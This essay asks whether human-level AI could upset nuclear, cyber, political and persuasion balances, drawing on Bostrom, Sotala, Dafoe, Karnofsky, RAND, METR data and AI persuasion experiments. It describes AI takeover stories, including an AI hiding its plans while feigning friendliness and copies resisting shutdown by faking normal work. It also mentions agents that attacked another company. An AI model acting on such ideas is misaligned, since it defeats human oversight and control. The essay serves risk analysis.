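# Could human-level AI destabilise society by strengthening existing technologies?

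## What the argument claims and where it comes from

Human-level general AI is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Researchers who fear a catastrophe from AI have mostly had in mind superintelligence, a machine far better than the best people at nearly everything. Some argue that human-level AI would be dangerous enough, even without new kinds of weapons, because it could make existing technologies more harmful. These include nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, missiles, drones, computer networks, mass media and electronic surveillance. The harm they do is limited partly because using them well takes many skilled people, a lot of time and a lot of money. AI that supplied skilled work cheaply would weaken that limit.

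Societal balances might then give way. These are situations in which rival parties restrain each other because none can gain by acting alone. Examples include the balances between two nuclear powers, between hackers and the people who defend networks, and between a government and the officials and citizens whose cooperation it needs.

Authors in this field use the word "catastrophe" for very different amounts of harm. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, defines it as serious damage on a global scale with at least ten million deaths, or roughly one in every 800 people now alive. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses it to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a permanent dictatorship. An argument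 can therefore show that AI could cause a catastrophe in Sotala's sense without showing that it could cause one in Bales's.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers build human-level general AI, and its owners can run it in large numbers.
2. These systems make manipulation, hacking and research faster and cheaper.
3. Faster and cheaper manipulation, hacking and research strengthen technologies that already exist.
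4. Existing balances depend on those technologies being slow, costly or hard to use.
5. Some of the balances fail before people adapt.
6. A failed balance can become a catastrophe.

Because the argument needs all six premises to hold, it is weaker than it looks. If a reader gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has a chance of 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. However, premises 3 to 6 need to hold together for only one balance, and there are several candidates. Sotala calls such a case disjunctive, meaning that A or B or C could happen and any of them would be bad. If the first two premises held, and five balances each had an independent 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

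These numbers are invented, and the 41 per cent figure rests on the assumption, probably false, that each of the five balances holds or fails independently of the others. A society that adapts well in one area may adapt well in others, which would lower the figure, while harms that worsen one another would raise it. The calculation still shows that doubt about an early premise weakens every route, whereas doubt about bioweapons, for example, weakens only that one.

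### Two terms from security studies

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for more arms. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road are a rough analogy. Each can see the other's price and match it within minutes, so neither wins customers by cutting first, and both leave their prices alone. If either owner could cut prices when the other couldn't respond, each would have reason to go first and to fear that the other would.

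A nuclear state's ability to respond to an attack is called second-strike capability, and it depends on enough weapons surviving to retaliate. A state that doubts it has this capability has a motive to use its weapons early, and a rival that knows of the doubt has a motive to strike first.

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to prevent it. For example, a bicycle thief with bolt cutters can beat a cheap cable lock, so owners buy steel locks that bolt cutters cannot get through. When cordless angle grinders became cheap, the balance shifted towards thieves, although bicycles and locks had not changed. Lock makers have since introduced more expensive locks that resist grinders. According to the argument, cheap AI would shift the balance towards attackers in roughly the same way for older technologies. Much of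 the disagreement is over how quickly defences would catch up.

A balance can be stable even when attacking costs less than defending. Defending a city against nuclear missiles costs far more than attacking it, so countries deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. Proponents therefore have to show both that AI makes some kind of attack cheaper and that it weakens whatever holds attackers back.

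### From superintelligence to a lower bar

The best-known version of this worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, lists them with their uses.

| Superpower | What the AI would use it for |
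|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

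Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. In his takeover story, researchers build an AI that helps them improve it. Eventually the AI does most of this work itself and acquires any superpowers it lacked. It then plans in secret while pretending to be friendly, and later acts in the open, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition. The AI gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world.

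The human-level argument covers most of the same capabilities, including strategy, persuasion, hacking and research, but does not require AI to be better at them than people are. People already do these jobs, and a large supply of competent AI workers in any of them might matter even if no single worker was remarkable.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed the book, objected that Bostrom had assumed a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size that preceded humanity's rise. Davis replied that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect, and asked whether a supercomputer might compare to a human as an elephant compares to a mouse. His objection applies mainly to minds beyond the human range, which nobody has experience of. It is weaker against the human-level version of the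 argument, since everyone has some idea of what a good programmer or propagandist can do. It still applies in part, because more intellectual labour adds little power where something else is scarce, such as laboratory space or access to a weapon.

The argument assumes that balances fail before people adapt. In the reading group's discussion, one participant worried that an AI skilled only at trading might gather trillions of dollars and give its owners dangerous leverage. Another answered that the world would shut the electronic exchanges before it tolerated this, and that anyone who wanted shares would have to go to the trading floor and sign paper. That seems right about trading. A society can sometimes preserve a balance by giving up the technology used to attack it, if it can manage without it. It is harder to say what a country could give up if its missile submarines had become easy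 to find.

Sotala argued explicitly that an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. He thought that discussion had focused on one story, in which a laboratory builds a general AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. He agreed with critics that this story was too specific and had too many burdensome details. He asked instead which abilities would let an AI do the damage, and called these crucial capabilities. He concentrated on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, but said there were no doubt others. An AI might have one of these capabilities while being unimpressive at everything else.

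Sotala replaced a decisive strategic advantage with a *major* strategic advantage, which is "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society" without the power to dominate it. For example, an AI that wrecked civilisation and destroyed itself in the process would cause a catastrophe without dominating anything.

Sotala also recognised that a lower threshold is harder to identify. How good an AI must be at biological warfare to pose a major risk depends on how good the world is at biological defence, so no fixed score on a test of ability can show when AI becomes that dangerous. As evidence that human-level intelligence is enough to cause enormous damage, he observed that whoever has authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. That is true, but the danger in this example comes from the person's authority, and their intelligence hardly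 matters. The example therefore supports the argument only where people give AI that kind of access, or where AI makes the access easier to get.

One of Sotala's points about timing anticipates the later concern with states. Suppose two AI systems could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to act first, so each may act early even with a poor chance of success. In one such scenario, which Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", systems of modest ability do catastrophic damage before people contain them. A nuclear power faces the same pressure to act early if it doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

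### From machines to states

In most of Sotala's scenarios the AI is still the party that turns on people. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directed Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, gave equal room to what governments might do to each other and to their own citizens. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda, named four sources of catastrophic risk:

- robust totalitarianism, which lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could make possible;
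- war between great powers, whether preventive (started now because the attacker expects to be weaker later), inadvertent or unmanageable;
- broadly superhuman AI whose goals do not fully match human values;
- value erosion, in which competitors repeatedly give up things they care about in order to keep pace.

As worded, only the danger from misaligned AI requires superhuman machines, although the agenda as a whole predicts superhuman abilities in strategic fields within decades. Dafoe seems to have expected some of the danger sooner, since a set of his conference slides lists nuclear stability among the extreme challenges from "near-term AI" and mentions autonomous escalation and nuclear forces left exposed by better intelligence gathering, hacking and drones.

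Dafoe's later handbook chapter, which has the same main title, *AI Governance*, reworks the clusters. It groups totalitarianism with inequality and social turbulence. It keeps value erosion and war between great powers, and adds the possibility of a "flash war" that escalates faster than humans can manage. It treats controlling AI as part of an older problem of political order, how to keep armies, parties and corporations under control, which societies have only ever partly solved.

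The chapter also gives a general reason to believe that balances depend on how existing technologies work. Dafoe treats AI as a general purpose technology, like printing, steam engines or electricity, which feeds into many processes and makes further inventions possible. Such technologies disrupt existing processes and the political relations that rested on them. History gives the argument only limited support, because general purpose technologies have driven long-run growth as well as making some countries and groups rise and others fall. Dafoe judges the net effect of the past two centuries favourable to labour and liberal institutions. Since disruption is ordinary, proponents who expect a catastrophe must also argue that AI will move faster than earlier technologies did, which Dafoe finds plausible, or that it will upset a balance where even one failure would be catastrophic.

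Work that assumes much more capable machines lists very similar dangers. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assume cheap machines that replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. They worry about races in which developers neglect safety, and about newly invented "doomsday devices" that are cheap to build. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute list loss of control, misuse, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in as dangers of AI that substantially outperforms human experts in every cognitive field. These dangers closely match Dafoe's clusters, but estimates made for superintelligence, such as the likelihood of a great-power war, cannot simply be applied to human-level AI.

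American defence analysts took up the subject in 2025. That March, Jim Mitre of RAND, a policy research organisation, testified to a Senate subcommittee, drawing on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. His definition of artificial general intelligence covers both human-level and superhuman systems, so the five problems are not specific to human-level AI.

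Mitre calls the most dramatic problem "wonder weapons". An AI might become so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's networks that its owner could disable the enemy's ability to strike back in cyberspace. "Systemic shifts" would come as armed forces adopt AI at scale, changing the contests between hiding and finding, precision and mass, and central and dispersed command. "Empowered nonexperts" are people whom an AI, acting as a "malicious mentor", guides through making a dangerous weapon, although Mitre grants that knowing how to build one is different from building it. "Artificial entities" are AI systems autonomous enough to count as actors in world affairs, which might escape confinement and resist being switched off. The last problem, "instability", arises from the race to build such systems.

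There is some tension within this list. Mitre cites the history of military innovation as showing that adopting a technology well matters more than making a breakthrough first. Armed forces usually take a while to adopt a technology. If the same holds for AI, rivals would have time to respond, and the sudden wonder weapon would be less likely.

The instability problem is odder, and perhaps more worrying, because it could arise even if the AI doesn't work. Mitre argues that governments' beliefs about a rival's AI could become as critical as the AI itself. A state might start a war to forestall an advantage that its rival never had. It would only need to be convinced that AI would soon make some technology cheaper or more powerful. Mitre told the senators that the government should plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead.

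### Misuse, rebellion and competition

The argument comes in three versions: people misuse the AI, the AI acts against its operators, or competition produces harm that nobody intends. This division goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which added "structural" risks to the two categories analysts were already using, misuse and accidents. The accident category is broader than the second version of the argument, because it also includes failures such as a self-driving car misreading the road.

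Hacking can illustrate all three. A criminal gang could direct an AI to shut down hospitals for ransom. An AI with a narrow assignment could break out of its test environment and seize other people's computers to complete it. Or two governments, anxious to defend themselves, could break into each other's networks in peacetime because waiting looks riskier, and then be unable to tell preparation from attack in a crisis. Most of the problems Mitre lists fit one version each. Empowered nonexperts are a case of misuse and artificial entities a case of rebellion, while systemic shifts and instability come from competition. A wonder weapon could be a case of misuse or competition, depending on whether its owner wanted a war or feared that a rival would get the weapon first.

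Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain the competitive version, which is the least familiar, with the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading of the First World War's origins, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If the reading is right, the railways made the war more likely even though they worked as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the danger would shrink much if one person or organisation behaved better. Arresting the gang deals with the ransom attack, but replacing one anxious government with a calmer one may do little if its rival stays anxious. They apply the same reasoning to AI that might expose a country's nuclear forces, but say it remains to be seen how plausible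 that scenario is.

Bales has since developed a full argument that does not centre on AI rebelling against humans. He assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to engage with it, and that no AI pursues its goals without limit. He argues that harms from misuse, accidents and competition could still add up to an existential catastrophe. He claims only that this scenario is plausible enough to deserve study. He deliberately leaves aside cases in which AI helps defenders more than attackers, so his paper cannot be used to judge how likely the catastrophe is.

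In practice, the versions overlap. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The crash looked like an accident, but competition played a large part in causing it. A regulator can counter such pressure within a country, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that there is no higher authority to do this when countries compete with each other.

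## Why human-level ability could be enough

An employer who wants another good programmer has to find a person who took about twenty years to raise and educate, while the owner of an AI programmer only needs more computing hardware. The expensive step is training, in which a developer adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well. The finished numbers are stored in a file that many computers can run at once.

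An AI no more capable than a person could still matter a great deal, mainly because it can be copied. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds that AI workers could think faster than people, specialise quickly and perhaps coordinate more easily. They also don't sleep. A full-time employee works perhaps 2,000 of the about 8,760 hours in a year, so a copy running constantly at human speed would do more than four years' work in one. New skills can be copied too. If a developer trains one copy to handle shipping records, the new file can replace the old one everywhere, whereas each human clerk has to be trained separately.

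The cost of a given level of ability has also fallen quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, gives an example. In late 2022 OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write). Less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop. The newest systems can still be expensive to use, however.

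### Counting the copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, turned the copying argument into numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely could do, and supposes that the copies cooperate to overthrow humanity. He sets aside the question of why they would. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trained it would have enough computing power to run a great many copies:

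copies running for a year = training compute ÷ compute to run one copy for a year

Karnofsky assumes that running one copy of a human-level AI takes 10¹⁴ arithmetical operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year. If training took 10³⁰ operations, the same amount of computing could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky says this is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves. It is also about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

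Both inputs are estimates that Karnofsky adapted from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, for a scenario in which human-level AI arrives around 2036. His running cost is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his training run is about ten times larger than Cotra expected anyone could afford by then. He points out that the report's central assumptions would give even more copies, but at a later date. The number of copies changes a great deal with the inputs.

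| Operations used in training | Copies, if each needs 10¹⁴ a second | Copies, if each needs 10¹⁵ a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | about 160,000 | about 16,000 |
| 10³⁰ | about 300 million | about 30 million |

The bottom row is roughly equivalent to the workforce of a large country, and the top row to that of a big or medium-sized company. 80,000 Hours gives a similarly wide range, from thousands of copies to hundreds of millions. Karnofsky's figure of 300 million therefore depends on an enormous training run. If developers found a cheaper way to reach human-level ability, human-level AI might arrive sooner but with fewer copies at first.

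The formula is also slightly misleading about time because it counts operations rather than machines. If training took four months, the same machines could then run three times as many copies at once as the table gives.

Even if there were few human-level AIs at first, their number might grow quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the amount of AI work each unit of computing can support, at a given level of ability, grows about tenfold a year. Together these would increase the AI "population" 25-fold a year, enough to turn 160,000 copies into 300 million in about two years and four months. But the tenfold figure rests partly on falling prices for models that match older ones on a test of general knowledge, and nobody knows whether the cost of human-level work would fall as fast.

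Karnofsky thinks that AIs could keep people from shutting them down by recruiting human allies to rent other servers for them, or by faking the signs of normal work on a company's own machines. He calls the idea that rival AIs would hold each other in check a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI, but says it fails if the AIs side with each other against people.

Karnofsky's answer only covers the case where AIs rebel. If governments and companies keep control of their AIs, each side's copies may still restrain the other's, and a large number of copies does not by itself upset a balance. Karnofsky thinks civilisation is fairly robust because it came through two world wars without seeming close to collapse. He writes that if misinformation or unemployment were the worst dangers from AI, he would probably still be working on global poverty. His estimate supports the claim that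 human-level AI could amount to a very large workforce, but he does not support the view that weaker disturbances would bring society down.

### What systems could do in late 2026

The copying argument only works if an AI is capable enough to be worth copying. The best-known measure of progress towards that point comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

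Horizons then grew faster than informed people expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours when the forecast was made, and its successor, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, by November the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

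These longer horizons are much less certain than the early ones. To find where a model succeeds half the time, testers need tasks that it often fails, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warned that they had nearly run out of such tasks. METR has since added longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of the human completion times for the new set are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

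A steady doubling of AI time horizons is also easy to read too much into. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

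Another difficulty is that METR's original tasks have answers that a computer can check. Developers train models by rewarding success, which works well for programming and mathematics but less well for choosing what to research next. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), written for METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues looked at abilities relevant to AI research. One new task asked models to design tests that METR could use in its own work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of these tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They made some progress on test design, where staff rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

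AI looks less capable in work inside the companies than on the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, an author and investor, estimates that the tasks AI completes 80 per cent of the time in real research are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear or impossible requests. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might finish the same job in as little as a tenth of the time, but that can explain only part of the gap.

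Naam's comparison is itself imperfect because he compares the companies' data with a time horizon predicted from a general index of ability, rather than one METR measured. Staff may also hand over harder jobs as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, he has good evidence that a week-long horizon does not mean a model can reliably do an employee's job for a week.

### How much of their own research AI does

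OpenAI and Anthropic have reported on how much AI speeds up AI development. These reports are a useful test of the copying argument because the developers have many copies of their models, know how to use them and have a strong incentive to do so.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step work, complete research tasks. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in November. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

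The amount of machine work has grown even faster. In September, OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Before June, the ratio had been below one. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that the ratio has since reached 5.7, and that by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

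The agents were not equivalent to 5.7 extra researchers at each desk. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data needed at least one human intervention, and that agents did little high-level planning. Researchers in most of the groups that iXBT describes credited people with all the main ideas behind the newest models, though one specialist in the early stage of training said an agent had suggested important ones.

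This labour was not especially cheap either. OpenAI values the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at the prices it charges customers, which would be $600,000 over 250 working days, as much as a very well-paid employee earns. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Its researchers clearly value the agents: when asked what they would give up to keep them for three months, their median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount.

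METR, which had access to internal data and staff, examined AI's effect on progress at Anthropic. It estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this share is uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

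Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep rivals from using it. The index behind the estimate also favours tasks that are easy to check. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis leaves AI's share in doubt, though it does not directly contradict METR, since a company can spend more on things other than training compute.

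Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, yet the index of progress rose only 1.9 times as fast as before. METR gave the staff's answers very little weight, and they may be too high. But both numbers could be right if AI sped up only part of the work. If AI made half of the company's work 12 times as fast and didn't change the other half, a project that used to take 100 days would take 50 days for the unchanged half and about four for the rest, so the company would move about 1.8 times as fast. Adding more copies of the AI would save at most those four days.

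### From many workers to an organisation

Copies of an AI need chips and electricity. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws up to 700 watts. By Karnofsky's estimate of the computation needed to run one copy, 160,000 copies would need at least 16,000 of these chips and 11 megawatts, which a single data centre can supply. His 300 million copies would need at least 30 million chips and 21 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. In practice chips run well below their maximum speed, so the real requirements would be higher, although newer chips do more computation per watt.

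Training has physical limits too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* projects that the largest training runs will grow about 10,000-fold from early 2025 before power and other constraints stop them, and it lists chip production and a shortage of data as further obstacles. At the historical rate of 4.5-fold a year, going from a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations to one of 10³⁰ would take about five years. In the meantime, the owners of large computing centres, mostly big companies and states, could run far more copies of an AI than a criminal gang could. That makes some kinds of misuse less likely, but it also gives most of the new labour to those who are already powerful.

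Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a person checking a document misses one error in five. If three people check it independently, all three will miss a given error less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2³). If three copies of a model also miss one error in five, but all miss the same ones, the second and third copies add nothing and 20 per cent of errors get through. Copies given different instructions would do somewhat better, and an owner can mix models from several developers. Still, more copies will usually increase the amount of work done faster than they increase its reliability.

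Large numbers of AI workers would also be hard to coordinate. Ten workers form 45 possible pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a thousand form almost half a million. Human organisations manage this with departments, managers, budgets and rules about who may decide what. A company that hired a million average people tomorrow would fall into chaos before it could set these up. AI agents have shown some ability to coordinate without instructions, as OpenAI's did when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but running a ministry or an army would require far more coordination than that.

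This objection is strongest against Karnofsky's scenario, in which the copies have to build their own organisation while hiding it from people. It is weaker if an existing organisation uses them. An intelligence agency already has managers, targets and legal powers, and may lack only enough analysts to read everything it collects.

Some work also needs very little coordination. A thousand copies of an AI can search a thousand programs for security flaws without exchanging a message, and a thousand others can each talk to a different voter. If half of them fail, the rest may still be useful, provided that failures do little harm and successes are easy to recognise. Designing a new weapon or planning a war needs more coordination, because one bad decision can spoil the rest of the work. Human-level AI is therefore likely to disturb existing balances first where the work divides into many small,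 separate jobs.

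## Persuading and manipulating people

Persuading voters is a job that many copies of an AI could easily share. But persuasion covers several abilities that threaten different balances. An AI might change the opinions of millions of people. That could upset competition between political parties, which restrains governments because they can lose the next election. An AI might also deceive one person, such as an official who then serves somebody else's purpose without realising it. The official would lose their independence, and if this became common, the public might lose trust in institutions like courts and election offices. Finally, an AI might plan a campaign against opponents who respond to each move, which could let one party keep beating the others. Researchers have measured AI's ability to change opinions far more thoroughly than the other two abilities.

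### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) provides the broadest evidence. In this British study, 76,977 adults discussed politics by text with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

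Models instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those instructed to offer facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some methods that human campaigners use did worse than the simple instruction, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's experiences. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, which is evidence against the common fear that AI will sway people by finding each person's weaknesses.

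Models trained with ten times as much computation were about 1.6 points more persuasive, but a method that needs less computation could do more. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent only that one. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A group without a large computing centre could therefore have a persuasive chatbot, even if it couldn't run millions of copies.

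People seem harder to persuade about candidates they already know well. In late summer 2024, a team that included David Rand of MIT had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at 2 to 3 points out of 100. The conversations seldom changed how anyone planned to vote. Rand told Scientific American that the effect was not huge, though substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The team found much larger effects on a Massachusetts ballot question about psychedelic drugs, and in Canada and Poland. In those two countries, chatbots moved people about 10 points towards a candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

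Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have put some of them on guard. But unlike most voters, they had agreed to sit through the conversation.

### Contests with expert persuaders

A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with competitive debaters and professional persuaders. Its experiments randomly matched 6,923 people with a human or an AI, without telling them which. In most of the experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten British policies in a conversation with a median length of 14 minutes. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

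| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The coaching made no statistically clear difference to their results.

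The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. The debaters had taken 95 seconds to write about 54 words per message, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. So the AI appears to have argued about as well as very good debaters, and won because it could fit in about three times as many factual claims as it managed at human speed. This is close to what the human-level argument predicts, since the advantage came from the quantity of competent work. The rules of the experiment may have exaggerated that advantage a little, because debaters couldn't paste in prepared text, as a real campaign worker could.

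The same team also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The difference is large, but people were giving away at most £1, and the effect may not be the same for votes or large donations.

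### How long the effects last, and how true the claims are

Most of the persuasive effect fades, but some lasts for months. About a third of the shift in the American election experiment remained after one month, as did 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect in Britain. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had taken part in their contests, most of them about ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had any detectable effect on a new donation.

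A campaign's effect on voters only needs to last until polling day, so its fading protects elections less than it protects a society's settled beliefs. The researchers leave open whether repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the effect.

Chatbots can become less accurate as they become more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, 78 per cent of claims by a version of GPT-4o were accurate under most instructions, but only 62 per cent were when it was told to rely on facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that in the most persuasive setup they could put together, 30 per cent of claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent. But the errors themselves don't seem to persuade people, since telling a model to invent information made it no more convincing. Rand thinks accuracy falls because a chatbot that needs many facts eventually runs out of good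 ones.

If he is right, a better-informed model could be both persuasive and accurate. In the 2026 contests, some models did make more accurate claims than the human persuaders, but others were much less accurate. Whether listeners felt their partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

### From a conversation to an election

An effect measured among people who agreed to talk says little about an election until one knows how many voters would have such a conversation. A rough formula is:

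change in margin = 2 × shift in opinion × share of voters who have the conversation

The formula includes a 2 because a voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. It also assumes that a one-point shift on the 100-point scale makes one person in a hundred switch, which is generous given how few Americans changed their planned vote.

This estimate uses a shift of 2.5 points, the middle of the American range. Survey estimates of the share of adults who use chatbots for election information depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about that year's elections. Of these, 40 per cent, or about 3 per cent of all adults, had wanted suggestions on how to vote. *What does ChatGPT say about the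 election?* (CITP Blog, 2026), from a Princeton research centre, cites another survey that found 40 per cent had used AI for election information. The upper limit is the 49 per cent of adults who ever use a chatbot, according to *Why Don’t Some People Use Chatbots?* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Share who have the conversation | Change in margin at once, in points | Change a month later, if a third remains |
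|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 8% | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 49% | 2.5 | 0.8 |

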